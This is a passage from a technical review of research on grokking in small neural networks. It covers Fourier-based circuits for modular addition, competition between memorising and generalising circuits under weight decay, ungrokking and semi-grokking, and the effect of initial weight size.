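The network was a transformer with one layer, a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used all the training examples, so one epoch was one step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. All five runs, which started from different random parameters, grokked.

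Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the parameters. Fourier analysis splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies, and there are 56 possible frequencies modulo 113. We wouldn't expect a network that stored its answers one by one to favour a few of them. This network's embedding had appreciable weight on only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies.

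They then checked the intermediate steps. The weights that lead from the neurons to the logits were almost entirely combinations of ten waves, the cosine and sine of each key frequency, with an error below 0.55%. Along the ten matching directions, the neurons' activity contained the cosines and sines of w(a+b) that step 2 should produce, and these accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. Most individual neurons also specialised in one key frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in that frequency explained over 85% of the activity.

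Good fits like these could still miss something that the network needs. So Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of the computation and measured what happened to the loss on new pairs:

- They replaced all the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines, one per key frequency. There are about 1.4 million logits and the formula has five adjustable numbers. It explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.
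- Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%.
- When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give 4.73.

The most persuasive evidence is that the predictions improved when the formula replaced the real logits. If the formula were only a rough approximation of some other method, the predictions should have become worse. The improvement suggests that the unexplained 5% is mostly noise.

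### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could use two quantities to measure how much of it was present earlier in training. The restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the key-frequency waves that the algorithm uses. It falls as the generalising circuit gets better at the task. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only those key frequencies. Memorised answers spread over all frequencies, so they should survive this deletion almost intact. When the excluded loss rises, the network's correct training answers are coming to depend on the generalising circuit.

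| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely move for 8,000 epochs, even though the network is gradually replacing its memorised answers with computed ones. Its answers on the training data stay correct throughout. The sum of the squared parameters falls during this phase and falls more sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. In a typical run without weight decay, the excluded loss did not rise, so the network probably never formed the circuit.

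Accuracy on new pairs jumps long after the generalising circuit forms because the network adds the outputs of all its circuits together, and the memorising circuits contribute noise on new pairs. Suppose that on some new pair the generalising circuit scores the right answer 3 above a particular wrong one, while the memorising circuits score that wrong answer 5 above the right one. The wrong answer wins by 2. If weight decay then halves the noise, the right answer wins by 0.5, although the generalising circuit hasn't changed. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, so it doesn't improve until the right answer takes the lead.

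Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the noise was keeping the network from generalising. When they kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved during training, and the restricted network could generalise before the full network did. The jump in test accuracy therefore happens when training removes the memorised answers, after the network has learned the rule.

The other four runs went through the same phases. All five finished memorising by around epoch 1,400 but differed in when they formed the circuit and cleaned up. Neither measure can predict when a network will grok, and both depend on knowing which frequencies it will end up using. They explain a run only after it has finished, and developing them took a lot of manual analysis of one small task.

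### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the same change in individual neurons on a different task. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three mattered. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained with SGD and weight decay.

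To find which neurons determined the network's predictions, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed exactly the same. Before grokking, many neurons had to be kept. The number fell by orders of magnitude as the network grokked, and the five runs ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

These sizes match two networks that can be built by hand. One uses a neuron to detect each of the eight possible combinations of three numbers that are each 1 or −1. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. They suspect that the trained networks compute something similar, though they inferred this from the neuron counts and did not decode the weights. An even smaller version with four neurons exists, but training did not produce it in any of the runs.

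The history of these few neurons matters more for the question of mergers, because it shows that the general circuit grew beside the memorising one and displaced it. The few neurons were inactive during memorisation, and until shortly before the transition their weights were on average no larger than those of other neurons. Their weights then grew rapidly while those of the rest decayed. The neurons that had been active during memorisation grew slightly before grokking and then died away.

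The transformer trained on addition modulo 113 comes to use a sparse set of frequencies. Its neurons don't show the same concentration as the parity network's, since over 400 of the 512 take part in the final algorithm. Pope had proposed to test his hypothesis by checking whether a small group of neurons comes to matter for many outputs. The parity network behaves much as he predicted, but on addition his test would have missed the sparsity because it examines neurons rather than frequencies.

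### Do all networks learn the same algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs in the training set. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the rotation algorithm, including networks that trained on 60% or more of the pairs and generalised straight away, without grokking. The algorithm therefore does not depend on the delay. The frequencies varied from run to run. One of the other four runs used 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which appear in the main run. When networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay, their embeddings did not settle on a few frequencies, and in the runs with the weakest dropout the cosine formula explained less than 75% of the variation in the logits.

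Rotation turns out to be a special case of something broader. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied finite groups, which are sets of elements that combine by a fixed rule and in which every element has another that undoes it. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is S5, the 120 rearrangements of five objects that Power and colleagues had used. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Chughtai and colleagues described an algorithm that uses this fact:

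1. Look up the matrices for the inputs a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the right answer, ab.
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and take the sum of the numbers on the diagonal as the score. This sum is largest when c = ab, because the two matrices then cancel out.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the diagonal entries sum to 2cos(w(a+b−c)), the same score as before up to a factor of 2. Each frequency corresponds to a different set of rotation matrices.

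On S5, their main network used two sets of matrices. The first is the numbers 1 and −1, which mark whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Multiplying these signs shows whether the answer is even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 candidates but can't distinguish among the other 60. The second set consists of 4 × 4 matrices and can identify the answer. Together, the two sets explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Deleting the remaining 15% didn't change the loss, and using only the two fitted components reduced it by 70%. The network learned the signs at around epoch 250 and the 4 × 4 matrices only at around epoch 50,000.

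Networks consistently used this method across groups, network designs and random starting weights, but varied in which sets of matrices they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports weak universality, where networks share underlying principles, and counts against strong universality, where they all contain the same circuits.

Later researchers have disagreed about where to draw the line between one algorithm and two. The main complication is that some networks add the embeddings of the two inputs before any neuron acts on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse a network of this kind. In a neuron with frequency w and a fixed offset φ, the sum of the two waves is

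cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) = 2 cos(w(x−y)/2) × cos(w(x+y)/2 + φ)

Squaring this doubles the angle, which turns w(x+y)/2 into the w(x+y) that the network needs. (Real neurons usually apply a different function with a similar effect.) Squaring also leaves behind a factor of cos²(w(x−y)/2), which depends on how far apart the inputs are. Modulo 7 with k = 1, this factor is only 0.05 when the inputs differ by 3, so the neuron contributes almost nothing on those pairs. With k = 2 it is 0.81. This network therefore has an additional reason to need several frequencies, since some give a strong signal on pairs where others give a weak one. The trigonometric identities that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer do not contain this factor.

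*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) contrasted two mechanisms, and He and colleagues credit it with pointing out that this factor is the second method's weak point. The title of McCracken and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Uncovering a universal abstract algorithm for modular addition in neural networks*, instead emphasises what the networks share. Much of this disagreement is about how much detail a description should include. Both methods use waves of a few frequencies and add up the waves' contributions to each answer's score, but they compute those contributions by different steps and fail on different inputs when a frequency is missing. The similarities matter more for Pope's hypothesis, because both kinds of circuit help with every training example.

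### How frequencies compete

The random parameters of an untrained network contain a little of every frequency. He et al. asked how most neurons end up with just one. They studied a 512-neuron network on addition modulo 23. For most of the analysis, they trained it on all the pairs, so that there was nothing to memorise and no grokking.

While the parameters are small, each frequency in each neuron grows independently of the others. Two properties determine how fast. One is its current size in the neuron's input and output weights. The other is its alignment: the offset of the output wave has to be twice the offset of the input wave, because squaring doubles the angle. Writing α and β for the sizes of the input and output waves and D for the misalignment, the growth rates are approximately

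rate of α = 2p × αβ × cos D

rate of β = p × α² × cos D

where p is the modulus. Training also pushes D towards zero, so frequencies become better aligned as they grow, and better alignment makes them grow faster.

Under these equations, a small initial lead becomes a large one. Suppose one neuron has two perfectly aligned frequencies, with output waves of size 1 and 0.9 in some small unit, and input waves √2 times as large. Each output wave then grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, β². When the larger wave reaches 10, the smaller is at 4.7, and when the larger reaches 100, the smaller is only at 8.3. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting values determine which frequency dominates. They proved that when all frequencies start at the same size, the best-aligned one comes to dominate with high probability. The proof assumes small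 starting parameters, training on every pair, neurons that square their input, and no weight decay.

A frequency that dies out in one neuron can still dominate another, and all 11 possible frequencies survived across the 512 neurons. When every frequency is present in equal strength, their contributions to the wrong answers nearly cancel out, as in the last column of the table for 3 + 5. In this kind of network, two peaks remain at 2x and 2y, but they are smaller than the peak at the right answer.

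To study grokking, He and colleagues then held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay. This part of their account rests on experiments rather than proof. They also found three stages, though not quite the same ones as Nanda and colleagues:

- The network memorises the training pairs by about step 2,200. One frequency has already begun to stand out in each neuron, with a lot of noise at other frequencies.
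- Up to about step 10,000, the dominant frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others. Test loss drops sharply.
- The training loss is now so close to zero that weight decay is the main force left. The parameters shrink, and test accuracy creeps up to 100%.

The transformer's parameter norm was already falling while the circuit formed, whereas this network's kept growing through the first stage of generalisation. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different networks, moduli and shares of training data, but evidently a network can begin to generalise without its parameter norm falling.

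The more important difference is that the parity network memorised and generalised in largely separate neurons, whereas here the memorised solution is a noisy version of the final one, in the same neurons. The network generalises once weight decay has removed the noise. Describing a "memorising circuit" and a "generalising circuit" as two competing objects is therefore natural for the parity network but somewhat artificial here.

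### Do shallow circuits merge?

Pope was right that the general circuit develops gradually. In the transformer, the restricted loss falls for thousands of epochs before the test loss does, which is hard to reconcile with the random drift that Shah suggested. The change also resembles the blend of two algorithms that one of Pope's commenters described.

The circuits that researchers have found combine frequencies. Each frequency covers the whole table from the start but is too weak to determine the answer alone, so the network becomes accurate by adding them up. Pope expected different building blocks, circuits that are each right in their own region of the table. The signs on S5 resemble the frequencies in that they help with every example but can't answer any without the 4 × 4 matrices, and the network keeps the signs afterwards. None of these studies observed separate memorised answers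 merging into a broader circuit. In the parity network, new neurons displaced the old ones, and in the network of He and colleagues, weight decay pruned what was already there.

The loss spikes are not much help to Pope either, since many of the one-layer transformers grokked without slingshots.

The one real example of an intermediate step comes from Merrill and colleagues, who trained a transformer on addition. Before grokking, its accuracy on new pairs matched the share of pairs that one could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer in the training set. On division, where the order matters, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero until the network grokked. So the addition network had learned that a + b equals b + a well before it learned to add, and its "memorising" circuits already generalised a little. This is the kind of modest broadening that Pope had in mind, though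 nobody has shown that it helps the network learn the full rule.

He and colleagues also found a pattern that fits Pope's underlying argument about reinforcement. Their network adds the two embeddings, so it treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 identically. If both are in the training set, they reinforce the same answer twice. The network memorised these doubled pairs first, by about step 1,000, while its accuracy on pairs that appeared in only one order fell to zero. It memorised the single pairs afterwards. The obvious explanation is that the doubled pairs got twice the reinforcement, which gave them an advantage even while the network was only memorising answers.

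Reinforcement can't explain which frequencies a network ends up using, though. Frequencies 14 and 15 both help with every pair in the table, so they are equally general in Pope's sense, but the network in Nanda and colleagues' main run used only one of them. The starting values that He and colleagues identified explain this better.

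## Why does the generalising circuit replace the memorising one?

Memorised answers and the rotation algorithm are equally correct on the training pairs, so training accuracy can't explain why one replaces the other. Varma and colleagues argue that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same logits from smaller parameters, so a network trained with weight decay can lower its total loss by relying more on that circuit. They predicted from this that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if they removed enough of its training data, and it did.

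### How weight decay favours the cheaper circuit

The total loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty of (α/2) × (parameter norm)². As an invented example, suppose α is 0.001 and a network gets its logits from memorising circuits with a squared norm of 400, so the penalty is 0.2. If a generalising circuit can produce the same logits with a squared norm of 100, switching to it cuts the penalty to 0.05 and leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. The total loss can therefore still fall even though the network already gets every training example right.

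Cross-entropy loss adds to the effect because it keeps falling as the logits grow, even after every training answer is right. Each circuit therefore grows until the benefit of larger logits no longer outweighs the added weight decay penalty. An efficient circuit increases the logits more for the same increase in its parameters, so it stops growing at a larger size. As it grows, the model becomes more confident on the training examples, which weakens their gradient on every circuit, and weight decay then shrinks the memorising circuits.

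Whether the less efficient circuit disappears or only weakens depends on how quickly logits grow with parameters. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the logits by c^κ. With one layer, doubling a circuit's logits quadruples its squared norm, so it is cheapest to keep several circuits at moderate strength. With three layers, doubling the logits raises the squared norm only 1.6 times, so it is cheapest to put everything into the most efficient circuit. The dividing line is κ = 2. Below it, the best solution gives each circuit a strength proportional to

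P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

where P is the norm that the circuit needs to produce logits of a standard size. For κ = 1, a circuit that needs twice the norm ends up with a quarter of the strength. The proof assumes that all the circuits produce identical logits on the training data and that their squared norms simply add up.

### Three conditions for grokking

Efficiency explains where training ends up, but not why the network memorises first. Varma and colleagues therefore propose three conditions that together are enough for grokking:

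1. Two kinds of circuit can fit the training data, one that generalises and one that memorises.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit develops more slowly.

They checked this with a small simulation that uses two fixed lookup tables, with 113 possible answers, instead of a real network. One table is right on the training and test data, while the other is right on the training data but confidently wrong on the test data. Gradient descent changes only how strongly each table contributes to the logits.

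To control the speed of learning, they made each strength the product of two adjustable numbers. The first starts at zero, and its gradient is proportional to the second, so a small second number means slow growth. The second number starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising one, so the memorising table's strength grows 40,000 times as fast at first.

| Version of the simulation | Norm needed by generalising / memorising table | Result |
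|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 1 / 2 | Grokking: the generalising table starts to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then displaces the other |
| Generalising table less efficient | 4 / 2 | The generalising table never grows, and test loss stays high |
| Both tables learned at the same speed | 1 / 2 | Test loss falls together with training loss, with no delay |

In the grokking version, κ was 1.2, so by the formula above, the generalising table is eight times as strong as the memorising one at the best solution. The researchers did not run a version without a generalising table, but nothing in such a version could have lowered the test loss. The simulation shows that the three conditions are sufficient in a model built to contain them, but not whether real networks meet them.

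Song and Ye have since measured how many epochs real transformers need to generalise on modular division, and how many they need to memorise a random-label dataset of the same size. The small networks that learned without a delay generalised in fewer epochs than they needed to memorise the random labels, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. As networks grew, the time to memorise fell more steeply than the time to generalise. Consistent grokking began near the size at which the two times crossed, though the two sizes differed systematically.

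A larger modulus gives the network more pairs to memorise, which slows memorisation. From their fitted curves, Song and Ye calculated that above a modulus of about 168 no network of any size would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, for every size they tried, at least one of the ten runs showed no delay. This fits the third version of the simulation, in which learning at equal speeds removes the delay. One weakness is that the measured time to generalise may include some memorising, since a network can do both at once.

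### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain why the generalising circuit should be more efficient by considering what happens when the training set grows. The generalising circuit already gets new examples right, so its norm stays the same however many are added. The memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and needs extra norm to store it, so its norm grows with the training set.

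Suppose, again with invented numbers, that producing logits of a given size takes a squared norm of 100 for the generalising circuit and 0.1 per example for the memorising one.

| Training examples | Squared norm to generalise | Squared norm to memorise | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 50 | Memorising |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | Equal |
| 4,000 | 100 | 400 | Generalising |

The critical dataset size here is 1,000. Training should eventually favour the generalising circuit above this size and the memorising circuit below it. Some tables are too small to reach the threshold. Addition modulo 7 has only 49 pairs, and memorising them all would require 4.9 on the same scale, less than the generalising circuit requires.

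The number of examples at which the two penalties are equal does not depend on the strength of weight decay, α. The penalties are (α/2) × 100 and (α/2) × 0.1 × D, where D is the number of examples, so they are equal at D = 1,000 for any α above zero. This assumes that the ratio of the penalties stays the same when stronger decay shrinks the network's logits. The strength of weight decay can still affect how long grokking takes.

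### Measuring efficiency

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer much like the one Nanda and colleagues had decoded. They first measured how large the weights had to be for each circuit to produce logits of a given size, which required networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained the memorising networks on random labels. They trained the generalising networks on large parts of the addition table and checked that waves of the form used by the rotation algorithm made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random starting parameters, and compared networks with similar logits.

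As predicted, the random-label networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when they had more examples to store, while the norm of the generalising networks did not depend on the dataset size.

Results varied a lot between runs, however, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones. The researchers suggest that many circuits can implement the same algorithm, for example with different key frequencies, and that the starting parameters determine which circuit the network finds. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, 2026) provides some support for this. On modular addition, different training methods produced the same Fourier-based algorithm in circuits that used between 60% and 99% of a layer's neurons. This shows that the algorithm alone doesn't determine the size of the circuit, although size here is measured in neurons rather than by norm.

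The simulation assumes that a circuit's logits grow as a fixed power of its norm, but in a later discussion of the paper, one of the researchers said that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict this. Random labels are also an imperfect stand-in for memorised sums. A network that memorises addition can use one stored answer for both 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, which it can't do with random labels, so the experiment may overstate the norm needed to memorise real sums.

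The researchers also followed the two circuits through an ordinary grokking run. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm was at its highest. By step 1,500 the norm had fallen, and the generalising circuit gave the correct answers larger logits than the memorising circuit did. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The researchers measured the memorising circuit by subtracting the rotation algorithm's contribution from the logits, which probably understates memorisation. But the order of events agrees with the hidden progress that Nanda and colleagues had found.

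### Ungrokking

The critical dataset size implies that grokking should be reversible. With the invented numbers above, if a network learns the rule from 4,000 examples and then continues training on only 500 of them, the rule still gives every right answer, but storing the 500 answers would incur half the weight-decay penalty that the rule does. Weight decay should then move the network back to memorisation.

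Varma and colleagues trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full addition table, then continued training them on a small subset of it. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. The networks had previously trained on the removed pairs, and they lost the answers without seeing any new or contradictory examples.

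Final accuracy dropped steeply as the subset shrank, from near perfect to near zero. In one set of experiments, with ten runs at each of seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, networks given around 800 to 1,000 pairs ended at roughly 70% accuracy. As the theory predicts, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where the drop occurred. The researchers also found ungrokking on other modular-arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of those the position of the drop did not depend on weight decay either.

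This resembles catastrophic forgetting, but catastrophic forgetting usually involves new examples. It also wouldn't by itself suggest that there is a threshold in the amount of old data, or that the strength of weight decay doesn't matter.

Ungrokking is also hard to reconcile with several rival explanations of grokking. If networks grok late because good internal representations are hard to find, a network that has already found them should not lose them. Under Shah's earlier idea of random drift, a network that can drift away from the general circuit should sometimes ungrok when training continues on the same data. This did not happen, even though the researchers often trained for far longer than it took to grok. If a network cannot drift away, it should not ungrok on a smaller dataset either. In the later discussion of the paper, Shah conceded that random drift was wrong and that Pope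 had been right about gradual development.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits need about the same parameter norm, and the theory allows two outcomes. If the total norm is lowest when it is concentrated in one circuit, each network should end up either memorising or generalising. If it is lowest when the two circuits share it, a network should memorise first and then improve only partly on new pairs, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

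Semi-grokking was difficult to produce. Networks take extremely long to grok on small datasets, and the dataset size at which the two circuits are evenly matched varies from run to run. The researchers therefore trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of this critical size, hoping that a few would happen to have evenly matched circuits. At least six had clearly semi-grokked by the end of training, one of which finished at 83% accuracy on new pairs.

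Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before changing again. In one run with 1,532 pairs, about 12% of the table, test accuracy rose to around 55% at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit, and they guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training, so it is unclear how many of the six had reached a stable balance. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because of this uncertainty, and because its absence would not have refuted the theory.

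The two experiments also give different thresholds. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended at around 70% accuracy, which ungrokking networks reached with less than half as many pairs. If the critical size depended only on how efficient the two circuits are, the starting point shouldn't matter. In a related comparison on small datasets, networks that started from the generalising solution always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random parameters. So the networks trained from scratch had not found the solution with the lowest loss, even after training had settled. The researchers call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

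### Norm minimisation after fitting

Comparing the costs of two circuits tells us which is the better place to end up, but not whether gradient descent can get there. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a theorem about the path. It describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a very small weight decay of strength λ:

- At first, the parameters move almost exactly as they would without weight decay, until they reach a solution where the training loss can no longer push them anywhere.
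- After a time of about 1/λ, they begin to drift through the connected set of such solutions, always in the direction that reduces the norm fastest while staying in that set.

A model with two weights shows both stages. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proved a similar result for networks trained with squared error, and also trained a model that predicts w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. If the weights start at (−1, 1), training raises both equally, so they first reach about (0, 2). The model then gives 10 for 3 + 5, because it ignores the first number and doubles the second. Weight decay slowly moves the weights along the line where they still add up to 2, until they reach about (1, 1). There the norm has fallen from 2 to 1.41 and the answer to 3 + 5 is 8. Training loss was very low after 10 steps, while test loss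 took a few hundred.

The drift slows as weight decay gets weaker. In Boursier and colleagues' formulation, the distance to (1, 1) shrinks to 37% of its starting value in time 1/λ, which is 100 if λ is 0.01 and 1,000 if λ is 0.001. The endpoint is nearly the same in both cases, which fits the claim that the strength of weight decay affects the timing of grokking more than its outcome.

The theorem doesn't guarantee better answers on new data. Suppose the true rule had been "double the second number". The same training example would fit, and the model would first reach the correct weights (0, 2), but weight decay would then move them to the incorrect (1, 1). Norm minimisation leads to generalisation only if the generalising solution has a smaller norm, which Varma and colleagues try to show by comparing the norms the solutions need. The drift may also stop at a point where no small change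 lowers the norm, even if a solution with a much smaller norm exists elsewhere. That could be why the networks trained from scratch on small datasets ended up with a higher training loss.

The proof also requires that training without weight decay would eventually settle at a finite solution. With cross-entropy, a network that fits its training data never settles, because larger logits keep lowering the loss. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiments that the efficiency theory is based on.

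The evidence outside the proof is encouraging but mixed. Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 table of numbers built from three underlying patterns, with half the entries hidden. The model fitted the visible entries by about time 1, using many more patterns than it needed. The surplus patterns faded from around time 100, and the model had recovered the hidden entries by about time 10,000. Musat trained small networks on modular addition with squared error and compared each update with the direction that would reduce the norm fastest without raising the training loss. The two were most similar during grokking. But in the network that He and colleagues studied, the norm was still growing when test loss began to drop, so norm minimisation can't explain the start of generalisation there.

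### Efficiency compared with reinforcement

Pope's explanation and the efficiency theory often make the same predictions, because a rule shared by many examples gets more reinforcement than a stored answer and also needs less norm per example. Both imply that more data and weight decay should favour the general circuit.

They come apart when the general circuit is expensive. The shared-weight model from earlier can show this if its two kinds of weight differ in efficiency. Let the logit for example i be

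0.1 × w0 + 3.16 × wi

Producing a logit of 1 then takes a squared norm of 100 from the shared weight w0, or 0.1 from each private weight wi, as in the table above. In one step of gradient descent from zero, each example changes w0 by 0.1 times the error, and the logit changes by a tenth of the change in w0. With D examples, the shared part of the logit therefore grows by 0.01 × D for every 10 that the private part grows (3.16 squared is about 10). The two parts are equal at 1,000 examples. The shared weight provides a third of the logit at 500 examples and four fifths at 4,000.

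So reinforcement gives the same threshold as efficiency in this model if we weight each push by how much it changes the logit. Pope instead counted how many examples a circuit serves, which gives no threshold. After the cut to 500 examples, all 500 still reinforce the general circuit, while only one reinforces each stored answer. By that count the general circuit should remain dominant, but in the ungrokking experiments it does not. Shah has also argued that semi-grokking would be hard to explain with Pope's account.

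In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, both lookup tables are right on every training example, so they get the same reinforcement. The generalising table still takes over because it needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs. Pope had suggested that a stored answer decays while the network trains on other examples. This couldn't happen in Varma and colleagues' real networks, which trained on the whole training set at every step and still grokked. Such forgetting may speed up grokking, but it can't be necessary.

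Researchers have tested frequency itself much less. A direct test would train a network on some examples many times more often than others, which would reinforce their stored answers more without changing the norm needed to store them. The closest evidence so far comes from the network that memorised sums appearing in both orders before those appearing in only one, but this concerns which answers a network memorises first, not whether a general circuit replaces them.

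### Where the efficiency theory may not apply

Varma and colleagues consider their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because some networks grok without weight decay. They suspect that something else in training favours the same circuits, and they think their theory is at least part of the explanation when weight decay is present. Parameter norm is also only one constraint on a network. Circuits share limited space in the network's internal signals and can interfere with one another, so a circuit with a low norm might still have other disadvantages. The theory also does not explain why the time to grok rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

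The theory's most important limitation for tasks outside arithmetic is its assumption that circuits fall into two separate groups, with nothing in between. The sharp jump in accuracy depends on this gap. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the researchers expect these to differ widely in speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define for language models because no single circuit gets all the training data right, so circuits can't be compared by how efficiently they produce the same correct logits.

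Even a fairly small task can have useful steps between memorisation and the full rule. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to produce the table of scores that a standard algorithm computes when it aligns two short strings of DNA letters. They added four random bits to each answer, which the network could only memorise. With more training data, the network took longer to memorise these bits, in line with the idea that memorisation gets harder as the dataset grows. But over a certain range of dataset sizes, adding examples let the network fit the training tables sooner, apparently because a partly learned rule already gave many of the answers. Accuracy on new tables began to rise while the network was still memorising, so on this task a more general circuit could start to help before memorisation was complete.

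## Why is the generalising circuit learned late?

The efficiency theory assumes that the generalising circuit develops more slowly than the memorising one, but doesn't explain why. Pope's hypothesis seems to predict that the generalising circuit develops faster, because a rule gets far more reinforcement than any stored answer. The model with one shared weight did learn the shared pattern first, and Chatterjee's networks learned correctly labelled images before mislabelled ones. Yet the division network of Power and colleagues memorised the half of the table it was trained on long before it found the rule.

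The generalising circuit is probably learned late because the gradients from different examples add up only once the network has features in which those examples resemble one another. The weights that the examples could share are available from the first step, but in modular addition the network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, and before training nothing in it connects 3 + 5 with 2 + 6. Several of the explanations below are about how slowly such features form.

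### Learning a structured representation

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied a two-part network trained on ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The embedding gives each number a position, and a decoder receives the sum of two positions and outputs the answer. Suppose the decoder has learned from the training data that 6 + 8 = 14. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder also gets 5 + 9 right without training on it. If the positions are random, it has to store the two answers separately. The researchers calculated an accuracy from the positions alone, and it closely matched the network's real accuracy.

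In their theory, training moves the positions until the sums coincide for training pairs with the same total. A rough count shows how much data this takes. Ten positions on a line have ten degrees of freedom, but the starting point and the spacing don't matter, so the training pairs must supply eight independent constraints. A group of n pairs with the same total supplies n − 1 constraints. There are 55 pairs (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one) and 19 possible totals. A random 40% of the pairs is 22 pairs, which cover about 13.5 different totals on average and so supply about 8.5 constraints, just over the eight needed. Liu and colleagues derived the same threshold of about 40% from their theory and observed it in trained networks. Above the threshold, more data makes the positions settle faster. This could explain why grokking time rises steeply on small datasets, which the efficiency theory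 doesn't explain.

If slow embeddings cause the delay, changing how fast they learn relative to the decoder should change its length. The researchers tested this by giving the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates. The model memorised when the decoder learned fast and the embeddings learned slowly, and it generalised without a delay when the embeddings learned somewhat faster than the decoder. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, applying weight decay to the decoder alone led to much earlier generalisation. With strong dropout in the decoder, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. The embeddings formed a circle when the transformer generalised, as the rotation algorithm requires.

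The small network is an easy test case because it is designed to add the positions, which is already part of the rule. The researchers' equations also leave out the decoder, so they predict the trend in training times better than the times themselves.

### Large initial weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the size of the initial weights. They trained networks while holding the parameter norm at various fixed values, then plotted the loss against the norm. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero everywhere above a certain point, like the letter L. Test loss was lowest near one particular norm and rose on both sides, like the letter U. A network that starts far above the best norm soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, but it generalises only after something shrinks its weights. If weight decay shrinks the norm at a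 rate γ, the wait is roughly

time to generalise ≈ ln(starting norm / best norm) / γ

Starting from twice the best norm, this gives 69 units of time for γ = 0.01 and 693 for γ = 0.001.

They tested this on small networks trained to imitate another network's outputs. When the weights started at half the usual size, the networks generalised quickly regardless of weight decay. When the weights started at twice the usual size, the networks generalised only with weight decay, and the time they took was inversely proportional to its strength.

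The researchers then induced grokking on ordinary data by using small training sets and enlarged initial weights.

| Task | Training examples | Initial weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | Enlarged | Fits quickly; test accuracy rises much later |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 1,000 | 6 times the usual size | Fits within 100 steps; begins to generalise around step 1,000 |
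| Predicting a property of molecules (QM9) | 200 | 3 times the usual size | Test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

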